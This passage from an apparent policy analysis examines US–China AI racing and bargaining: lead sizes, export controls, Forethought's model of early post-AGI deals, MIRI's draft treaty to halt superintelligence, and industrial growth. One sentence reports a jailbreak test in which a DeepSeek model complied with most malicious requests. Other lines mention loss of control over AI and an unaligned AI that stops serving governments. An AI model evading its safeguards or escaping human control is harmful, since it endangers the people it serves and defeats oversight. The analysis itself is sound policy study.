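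Some supporters of a bigger lead would start diplomacy now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead from about eight months to possibly more than two years, partly for leverage in negotiations. They would also fund technology that lets rivals check how each other's chips are used. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind those recommendations, wants Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to draft risk-management guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance, according to its full report. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, urged both governments to use that dialogue in September 2026 to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought it would be foolish not to explore the opportunity.

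### What the weaker side might do instead

The argument for America building a lead is also an argument for China reducing it. If being 24 months ahead gets America better terms than being eight months ahead, China can improve its own terms with every month it gains. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, applied the same reasoning to competition between companies, rather than to a treaty, in a September 2026 blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match or surpass Liu's own specialist skills within a year, but saw "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same thing anyway.

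A very wide gap would relieve some of this pressure. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In the simple model, a cost advantage of that size makes both sides spend much less on the build-up, though the weaker side still builds. But compute is only one kind of strength, and China's nuclear weapons and factories would make the overall balance less lopsided.

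Anthropic could answer that China's wish to build matters less if it can't get the chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that export controls have slowed China, but argues that they only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI. It points to DeepSeek, whose R1 model outperformed several leading American models using a fraction of the compute. Amodei drew the opposite lesson, writing in a passage quoted in a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview that DeepSeek's releases made export controls even more important. A delay could be enough for McGuire's purposes if an agreement came before it ended, but a permanent settlement would need the controls to work until AGI.

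China could also respond without matching American models. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can control the most advanced models, it might put "good-enough AI" into everything from barracks to factory floors, and obstruct American efforts to turn better models into real advantages.

The trailing side might even attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became durable. A wider lead could make that choice seem more urgent. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least initially. The offer of a deal is partly meant to prevent a first strike.

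### Why the leader would concede anything

A side with a growing lead gets better terms by waiting. In the simple model, a side that expects its cost advantage to grow from twofold to elevenfold can hold out for more than nine tenths of the prize instead of two thirds. It has a reason to sign early only if the other side already offers terms that reflect the larger lead, or if waiting is dangerous. Neither McGuire nor Anthropic says when the leader should stop extending its lead and make a deal.

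The leader has another reason to sign McGuire's safety agreement. McGuire argues that both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually require cooperation. America would benefit from Chinese safeguards however far ahead it was. But when the two sides divide resources, whatever one gets the other loses. The argument for negotiating from strength is therefore more convincing for safety rules than for a settlement that the weaker side could live with.

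Aschenbrenner's plan gives the leader a reason to be generous: avoiding a standoff or a last-ditch attack by the losing side. But he also argues that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would mean complete dominance, even over a nuclear power. He thinks better sensors could find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. China would then get almost nothing if it refused a deal, and it would know when it received the offer that only goodwill would hold the United States to its promise of noninterference.

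### How much strength a lead in models provides

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of Anthropic's assumptions. One is that a military could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". In research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, Ding found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons.

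Anthropic also worries that China could make up for slightly worse models by adopting AI faster than America. Ding thinks China's record suggests the opposite. For example, China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. If that pattern holds for AI, America could keep an advantage even with models about as good as China's, so a long lead in models would matter less.

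Ding's other main objection is that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls start to outweigh the benefits. The controls give China a reason to build a chip industry that no one can cut off, and ten years would give it enough time. Ding jokes that transformative AI is always two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's paper forecasts it by 2028.

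The joke was out of date by August, when Fist and colleagues described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with its cyber abilities doubling about every five months. Some of those abilities also spread quickly. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with its Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. Physical strength takes longer to build. As Bauschard points out, someone still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Ding's history is therefore a better guide to armies than to hacking. An 18-month lead might be worth a great deal in a cyberwar but much less in a war that depends on industrial production.

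### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A side that is two years ahead can stop to check whether its AI is safe without risking its position, but a side that is only two months ahead can't. Aschenbrenner suggested that the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. Anthropic adds that when Chinese labs are close behind, companies on both sides release models faster and governments become reluctant to regulate.

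According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei's September essay argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give researchers an extra year or two to work on keeping AI under control. A lead of eight months would be too short for that, but the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper might be long enough.

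But a country can't use the same months for both safety work and leverage. If it starts 24 months ahead and spends 16 of them on safety, it has eight left when negotiations begin, which is the gap McGuire considers too small. To keep its leverage, it would have to keep most of its lead. Safety research could still help the leader's bargaining position, since an AI it can't control is worth little as a threat, but the tradeoff remains unless China slows down too.

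A national lead also doesn't stop American companies from racing one another. To address this, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Without coordination, the companies could use up a lead over China by competing with each other and leave little of it for safety.

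Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at high levels. This is a reason to doubt that more competition always means more danger. It is not very strong evidence against Anthropic's position, because it concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the gap between them.

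The evidence on current safety practice is more favorable to Anthropic's argument. The company reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of last year. In a US government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support keeping the more careful developers ahead. They are weaker evidence of how far ahead those developers need to be, or of whether a Chinese lab would become more careful if it fell further behind.

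### Whether the leader's values are better for the world

Many people who want America to negotiate from strength would reject an equal split even if racing had no downsides, because they think the world would be better if democracies set the terms. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner's argument depends less on American values being correct. He argues that nobody knows what the right values are, so power should belong to systems that tolerate disagreement and can correct their mistakes. This is especially relevant to a permanent settlement, which might leave no later chance to correct anything.

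Ding shares the concern about surveillance but thinks Anthropic exaggerates what would follow if China kept pace. Ding thinks the idea that Chinese technology would spread authoritarianism repeats the mistake many people made when they expected the internet to spread democracy around the world.

It also matters who inside the leading country controls the lead. Amodei worries that soon neither governments nor companies will be safe to trust fully with AI, and wants to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and make military AI answerable to courts and legislatures. If the United States won the race before it had such safeguards, a small group beyond democratic control could end up negotiating for the country. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, distrusts the companies and especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has pointed out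 that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan reported, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends.

Countries other than China may object too. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's plan would leave out large parts of the world, although an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI would spread beyond the coalition's borders. It also argues that a closed group would struggle to check compliance or to be seen as legitimate. Amodei wants the coalition to expand, but countries that joined later would be accepting rules that others wrote.

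Even if democracies would use power better, that gives China no reason to accept worse terms. Its leaders can make the same claim about their own system and use it to justify a build-up. For Americans, the argument also depends on their chances of staying ahead, because terms that follow strength would favor China if China won.

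## The view that terms should be agreed before anyone is ahead

Neither the United States nor China can be sure of winning the race to superintelligence, and the loser might end up with almost nothing. Some people see this uncertainty as a reason to agree on terms now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggested that each country could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. Both might accept, because they would rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources than a 20 percent chance of all of it. A country that has already won has no reason to offer such a deal.

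*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, develops the argument in detail, responding to the common advice that humanity should put off permanent decisions until it understands the post-AGI world better. It compares an early deal to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but not after it has struck.

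### A guaranteed share or a gamble

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both are risk-averse and value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

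On this scale, 10,000 units score 4 and a single unit scores 0. At even odds, the gamble scores 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Economists call this amount the gamble's certainty equivalent, and each side would prefer any guaranteed amount above it. Matching it for both sides takes only 200 of the 10,000 units, which leaves 9,800 to share. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times the certainty equivalent.

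More generally, if the United States would win with probability *p*, its certainty equivalent is 10<sup>4*p*</sup> and China's is 10<sup>4(1−*p*)</sup>. The surplus is 10,000 units minus the two certainty equivalents.

| American odds of winning | The US needs at least | China needs at least | Surplus left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
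| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal suits both sides at any odds short of certainty, but if the United States has a 99 percent chance of winning, the most China could get is less than a tenth of the total. The United States would accept an even split until its odds reach about 92 percent, when the gamble becomes worth more than 5,000 units to it. China would do the same until its own odds reach about 92 percent, so an even split suits both sides while the American odds are between about 8 and 92 percent.

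Forethought also considers deals between individuals that don't depend on who is stronger. Suppose a boom and no boom are equally likely, and Annie and Bob will each have 100 units after a boom and 10 otherwise. Bob is risk-averse and Annie isn't, so he could agree to pay her 30 units if there is a boom in return for 8 if there isn't. Her average would rise from 55 to 66, and his certainty equivalent from 31.6 to 35.5. Similarly, someone who thinks resources would do far more good if a particular moral theory were true could buy claims on resources that take effect if a trusted AI judges the theory true. These deals give nobody a reason to build weapons, so only the deal between great powers matters for the race.

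### Why waiting might cost both sides

Forethought offers a proof that the expected surplus shrinks over time. The proof starts from the fact that a rational side's estimate of its odds already includes everything it expects to happen. If both countries expected export controls to widen the American lead next year, the American odds would already be higher today. News can still move the odds in either direction, but the expected change is zero.

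But a move away from even odds lowers the surplus by more than an equal move toward even odds raises it. Suppose the American odds are 80 percent, which makes the surplus 8,409, and next year's news is equally likely to move them to 70 or 90 percent. The surplus would be 9,353 at 70 percent and 6,016 at 90 percent, for an average of 7,685, which is 724 less than today.

The leader may still want to wait. Suppose each side always gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. Today the United States would get 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they waited for the news, the United States would get either 5,308 or 6,989, which it values as much as a certain 6,091. Waiting is worth only 3,759 to China, so China can offer the United States a few hundred extra units to sign now. Any division that gives the United States between 6,091 and 6,241 units leaves both sides better off than waiting.

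This side payment is Forethought's explanation of why a leader would concede anything. But the benefit of signing a year earlier is smaller than the drop in the surplus. A deal signed next year would still divide all 10,000 units, so waiting only makes the terms less certain. In this example, removing that uncertainty is worth about 150 units to the two sides together, not 724. Waiting does serious harm only if one side might win in the meantime and stop negotiating.

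### How much depends on risk aversion

The sides in Forethought's example accept an even split over such a wide range of odds because they strongly dislike risk. In the simple model of build-up, the sides care only about average outcomes, and a side prefers racing to an even split once its strength would win it more than about 71 percent of the prize. Even this narrower range exists only because a deal saves the resources the sides would spend on racing.

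Forethought's example includes no such cost. If its two countries cared only about their average outcome, the United States would refuse an even split if it had a 51 percent chance of winning. With a 90 percent chance, it would need about 9,000 units to accept a deal and China would need about 1,000, which would leave no surplus to share.

Milder risk aversion gives results in between. If the sides valued resources by their square root, as in another of Forethought's examples, an even split would suit both only when each side's chance of winning was between about 30 and 70 percent, and the surplus at even odds would be about 4,900. The range also depends on how much the loser keeps. With the original logarithms, but with 100 units left for the loser instead of 1, it would be about 15 to 85 percent.

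Governments and their citizens probably care much more about avoiding ruin than about owning a second galaxy. An AI that maximizes paperclips might not, because it would value the last ton of matter as much as the first. It would therefore not accept a smaller expected share of resources in exchange for less risk. This makes Forethought's argument stronger for a deal between governments than for one between AI systems that have stopped serving them.

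Risk aversion also makes a deal possible when the sides disagree about who is ahead. In the earlier example, America expected 80 percent of the prize and China expected 50, so no division could satisfy both. In Forethought's model, if they put their chances of winning at those same percentages, America would need at least 1,585 units and China at least 100, leaving more than 8,300 to divide between them. Even if each country thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning, an even split would satisfy both.

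### What happens when effort can change the odds

Forethought considers how news might change the odds, but not how the sides might change them by building data centers or weapons. How much a side gains by building these before a deal depends on how the sides divide the surplus.

Suppose the United States raises its odds of winning from 50 to 60 percent before the talks. If the sides divide the surplus equally, the American share rises only from 5,000 to 5,106 units. Under Nash's rule, it rises to about 5,940, almost as much as if neither side minded risk. On a logarithmic scale, the United States now has noticeably less to gain from a deal than China. Risk aversion can therefore lead both sides to accept an even split without doing much to discourage them from building up.

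A deal signed now, with fixed shares that both sides expect to last, would remove the reward for racing. In the simple model, two equal rivals would each keep 50 instead of 25. Forethought's surplus doesn't include this gain, so in this respect it understates the case for an early deal.

But great powers can't negotiate a deal overnight. If they know that talks will begin in a year and that the terms will reflect the odds on signing day, they have a year to try to improve those odds. They could buy chips, sabotage each other's data centers or seize disputed territory, as armies sometimes do before a ceasefire. The side payment would add to the incentive, because China would be paying the United States for being ahead.

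Forethought warns that if both sides know a temporary deal will soon expire, they might race for the strongest position from which to renegotiate, and the original deal might unravel. The same reasoning applies before the first deal is signed, when no agreement restrains them. An earlier signing date leaves less time to race, but it doesn't reduce what each side could gain by racing.

To remove the incentive to race before signing, the sides would need terms that ignore whatever they build before then. They could agree to a fixed even split, or measure each other's strength as of a past date. Both sides would accept an even split across a wide range of odds of winning, but one of them might still be able to get more. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would probably ask for more than half. Once the other side agreed to discuss that, strength would affect the terms again.

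Forethought hopes that early negotiators would choose fairer terms because they don't know who will win. It compares their position to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment associated with the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Forethought acknowledges that the veil would be only partial for real negotiators. They already know which country has more chips and better models.

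### Whether signing so early would be wise

Forethought considers the main objection to be that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. They might misjudge what they were giving up, even given what they could have known at the time. Forethought isn't worried about ordinary regret. A homeowner whose house never burns down may wish they had saved the premium, but buying insurance was still sensible.

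In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Governments today may understand the value of resources in space as poorly as those citizens understood the value of their vouchers.

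The best reply is that waiting can also be irreversible, because if one country takes everything, the loser can't use any wisdom it gains later. Forethought also argues that a future with at least two political systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and "moral trade", in which groups with different values each give way on what matters less to them. A single autocrat could impose one set of values on everyone and leave them nowhere else to go.

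A divided future could also be worse than a united one. Replying to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a forum summary of the paper, OscarD said that two rival camps in space might threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in competition. OscarD would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and give each country some influence over its decisions. Another reader pointed out that this would essentially be a value handshake. A shared superintelligence would end rival arsenals, but the countries would still have to decide how much influence each got, and strength could affect that too.

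Early deals could also harm people who have no say in them. Forethought's basic case for these deals is that they benefit everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. That's plausible when two people bet their own money. But if the US and Chinese governments divided the resources of the future, they would be giving away things that belong to neither of them, and other countries and future generations would get only what those governments chose to leave them.

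Those outsiders might get even less if one power won outright, which is a reason to prefer some deal to none but doesn't justify dividing everything between two countries. In Forethought's example, the countries could take 4,000 units each and set aside 2,000 for everyone else. At even odds, each would still get 40 times what the gamble was worth to it. Forethought mentions that the sides could spend part of the surplus on goods they both value morally, but its model doesn't require them to.

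Forethought proposes several safeguards, some of which would bring back part of the incentive to build up. One is a cap, such as a rule forbidding individuals to stake more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. If two governments applied the same cap to their own deal and left the rest to strength, the strength weight would still be 0.9. In the simple model, each side would build 22.5 units instead of 25.

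An expiry date similarly limits the damage from a bad deal. The first deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But expiry dates are much less useful when the parties are patient. For a side that discounts the future by 1 percent a year, the first 20 years make up only 18 percent of the value of permanent control, so most of the value would still be left to negotiate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, they make up 88 percent.

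The parties could also agree on grounds for canceling the deal. Courts already release people from some contracts that they signed under duress or by mistake, or that are grossly unfair. Forethought would allow broader grounds, and suggests that an AI model chosen in advance could judge whether the parties had misunderstood what they were signing. This would protect a side that had made a real mistake, but a side that had pulled ahead would have a strong reason to claim one, so it would have to be unable to influence the judge.

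In the forum discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that if the parties can trust a wiser judge to cancel a bad deal, they might trust it to write the deal as well. They could settle only the general principles now and leave later actors to interpret them fairly. This would lock in much less, but it would discourage a build-up only if the principles clearly prevented the stronger side from getting more.

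Forethought is cautious and would start by allowing a small number of the most promising deals, with strong safeguards. It is most enthusiastic about sharing between great powers, but considers this the hardest kind of deal to achieve.

### Agreeing not to build superintelligence yet

Another reader in the discussion, Michael Dickens, thought that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence at all, they should first agree not to build it. In his view, the world could decide what a superintelligence should do once people knew how to build one safely.

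The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

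The draft limits the computation developers can use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which used about four times the limit.

To make these limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to move all large groups of AI chips into declared facilities open to inspection. "Large" means more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. Because better methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount of computation, the draft bans research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It permits narrow uses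 such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

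Scher and colleagues admitted that no government was ready to sign the draft agreement, and that it would give up the American lead in AI. They thought the draft would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but warned that further progress in AI could weaken it. They wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research. If such systems already existed, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them.

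### Whether a halt removes the incentive or postpones it

The MIRI draft doesn't say who would get what after superintelligence. It suggests conditions for lifting the halt, including a research field with years of success in making AI do what people intend, strong controls against misuse, and an internationally monitored project to carry the work forward. If the countries still expected to divide the future according to strength, they could spend the halt building up whatever strength it permitted, such as automated factories, power plants and larger arsenals.

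A growing supply of chips is a particular problem for a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which compute keeps growing. In an illustrative example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, because compute doubles every six months and a secret project could use all the new chips. Detecting cheating in time therefore becomes more expensive, and the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries only until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

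Gan is concerned with cheating during a pause, but the extra chips would also matter when it ended. At the same rate of growth, compute would increase about a thousandfold during a five-year pause, such as the one from 2035 to 2040 in the plan by Kokotajlo's team. If the countries knew the restart date in advance, they could prepare for it much as they would for a scheduled settlement.

The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting its Executive Council limit the number of AI chips the world produces each year, to stop anyone from stockpiling enough for a quick breakout. The halt also has no scheduled end and could last for decades. Chips bought today would probably be obsolete by the time of a settlement, so buying them for that purpose makes little sense. Territory and heavy industry last longer, so a long halt might change what countries accumulate more than whether they do.

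The voting rule could help more. Because the Council must be unanimous, either country could refuse to end the halt, and the halt would continue if they failed to agree on the terms for restarting. Their disagreement point would then be life under the halt instead of a race or a war, and extra missiles would do little to improve it. This would hold only as long as neither country thought it could leave the agreement and win.

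Fear of disaster alone might maintain a halt for a while. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two competing firms that would both lose all future profits if AI development got too far ahead of safety. The firms race when the risk is low, hold back out of self-interest when it is high, and might do either in between. Holding back is harder to sustain if they can hide their progress. But if only fear restrains them, they will have less reason to hold back as safety improves, which is when the MIRI draft would allow work to resume.

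*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more skeptical of voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged, so the winner of the race still takes the prize. Agreeing in advance to share the prize would change those payoffs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that choose whether to race or pause, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage over the loser, the less the states need to fear catastrophe for a mutual pause to be stable.

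A related model of competition between companies, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), also suggests that the prize matters a great deal. Three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Removing the competition for the prize alone closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 percent if racing is assumed to be less dangerous. This result partly follows from the model's setup, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce the assumed racing speed. The model also concerns a commercial prize rather than a division of the future between states.

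Governments could combine the two kinds of early agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States is far ahead and China threatens war unless it slows down. The two governments agree to limits that fall mostly on the United States, and China might also get access to older AI models or a share of the economic gains. This bargain would cover the pace of AI, and it would still depend on strength because China would get it by threatening war.

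A halt could still make a better deal easier to reach. The negotiators Forethought describes have to agree before the race is decided, while each side can still improve its terms by racing. If a halt kept the sides' relative strength roughly constant, they could negotiate for years without either gaining much from delay. They would need to finish before the halt ended and limit the build-up of chips and weapons in the meantime.

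## Whether strength gathered now would count when terms are set

Countries have a reason to race now, or to agree not to, only if the chips, factories and weapons they could gather in the next few years will still affect the terms of a settlement. They might not affect the terms if one side pulls so far ahead that it never needs to bargain, or if later growth dwarfs everything that exists today. The AI systems that negotiate might also give less weight to what each side has built than to what it could have built, or they might refuse on principle to reward threats.

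### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes. Today, economies grow by a few percent a year whatever their size. If the American economy is eight times as big as the British one and both grow equally fast, it will still be eight times as big in a century. After AGI, an economy could turn its output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got bigger, so the ratio between a large economy and a small one would keep rising.

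Forethought illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40. When the larger has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller has only reached 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, and a 60–40 split of world output has become 98–2. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it could only hold for a while. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

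Trade makes it harder for a leader to pull away from other countries. If the leader has less than half of world output, the others can trade with each other and form a bigger economy than the leader's. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. A leader with more than half could threaten to stop trading, even if the break temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, and use the threat to get a trade deal that still let it pull away.

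Forethought is more worried that other countries would copy the leader's technology. AGI would be most valuable when combined with factories, machines and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies badly wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely form of that effort is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

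Such a bloc might not hold together. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, a group of 26 among them could then outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Forethought even considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery. If the machinery doubled in value every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to step in.

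A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AI systems do all the research, no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That is a big condition, because a country that could see itself becoming irrelevant would have strong reason to consider military intervention, which Forethought leaves out of its analysis. The leader might have to bargain because its rivals were still well armed.

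### How long an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, simulates what happens after one of two rival blocs gains a temporary lead in AGI. In the model, better technology leads to wider use, wider use improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and slow construction counteract these effects. The initial advantage fades after three months to two years, and the outcome then depends on these opposing forces.

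In about a fifth of the simulations, the follower closed the gap. In another 39 to 62 percent, depending on the assumptions, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. With quick investment, lengthening the initial lead from three months to two years raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 percent but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

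Sytsma deliberately drew the model's numbers from very wide ranges because there is no evidence for many of them, so these percentages are not forecasts. About 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps came from simulations in which a lead in technology was self-reinforcing. Without that feature, a follower could often recover. Sytsma also tested a package of measures to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion, starting when the leader was already five times richer. A medium-strength version prevented a 100-fold gap in about two thirds of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6 percent of those with it.

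*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that a rich country with AGI would not automatically turn it into power. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there might be no workable way to do so. Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a loss of control over AI, and political effects. Losing control could leave the country that built the AGI worse off than its rival.

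Stokes adds that AGI might arrive gradually, with no clear moment when everyone could see that one side had it. Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If both governments make such preparations, either side's lead in AGI might be short.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is more skeptical. It accepts that AGI could make better and faster decisions than people, but argues that political and military realities would make it less revolutionary than many expect. If governments shared this view, they would have less reason to race in secret or attack a rival before it reached AGI. If a lead in AGI turned into power slowly, there would also be time to reach a settlement, which the leader would still need.

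### What a tenfold head start is worth

If the sides do bargain, the value of what they have today depends on how fast the economy grows before then. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast it could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines did all the work and the economy put as much output as possible into building more machines, physical production could double roughly every year without any new inventions. With construction delays included, it would still double in well under two years.

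Suppose side A has ten factories and side B has one, and both double their factories every year. After five years A has 320 and B has 32, so A still has ten times as many. But suppose B automates its industry first and A can't copy it for a while. Ten is about 2<sup>3.3</sup>, so B needs 3.3 doublings to reach the ten factories A started with. That takes 3.3 years if B's factories double every year, but only about four months if they double every five weeks.

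| Doubling time | Time needed to make up a tenfold gap | Growth during an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 years | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 1.6-fold |
| 5 weeks | 4 months | about 120-fold |

McGuire estimates that the American lead in AI models is eight months. That lead is worth much less than having ten times as many factories if industry doubles once a year, but far more if it doubles every five weeks. A country therefore has something to race for in either case: a larger industrial base if it expects moderate growth, or getting the AI first if it expects extremely fast growth.

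A five-week doubling time has some support, since Forethought considers doubling times of weeks plausible at the limits of technology, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?* Binder expects growth to start much more slowly, with total production taking several years to double at first, because the world has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build more of them quickly. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

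Robot production now doubles about every three years, according to *How fast could robot production scale up?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A shortage of high-precision gears would currently limit humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Existing factories would therefore be most valuable in the first years after AGI, when everyone would want the same gears and machine tools. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian countries could still win the industrial race even if they lost the race to AGI.

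### Compute, territory and weapons

AI chips lose importance quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock keeps growing at that rate and every chip stays in use, today's chips will make up 40 percent of the world's AI compute in one year, 6 percent in three years and 1 percent in five. These shares may overstate the importance of old chips, because the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

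A company that buys chips in 2026 can use them to improve its AI and to earn the money for the next generation of chips, so the position they create can outlast them. Buying them only to use as leverage in 2031 would be a waste of money. The gap between the United States and China may also persist. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That 14-fold difference is equivalent to about three years of growth at the current rate. It will remain 14-fold if both countries expand equally fast, although comparing two data centers is a poor way to measure the gap between the countries.

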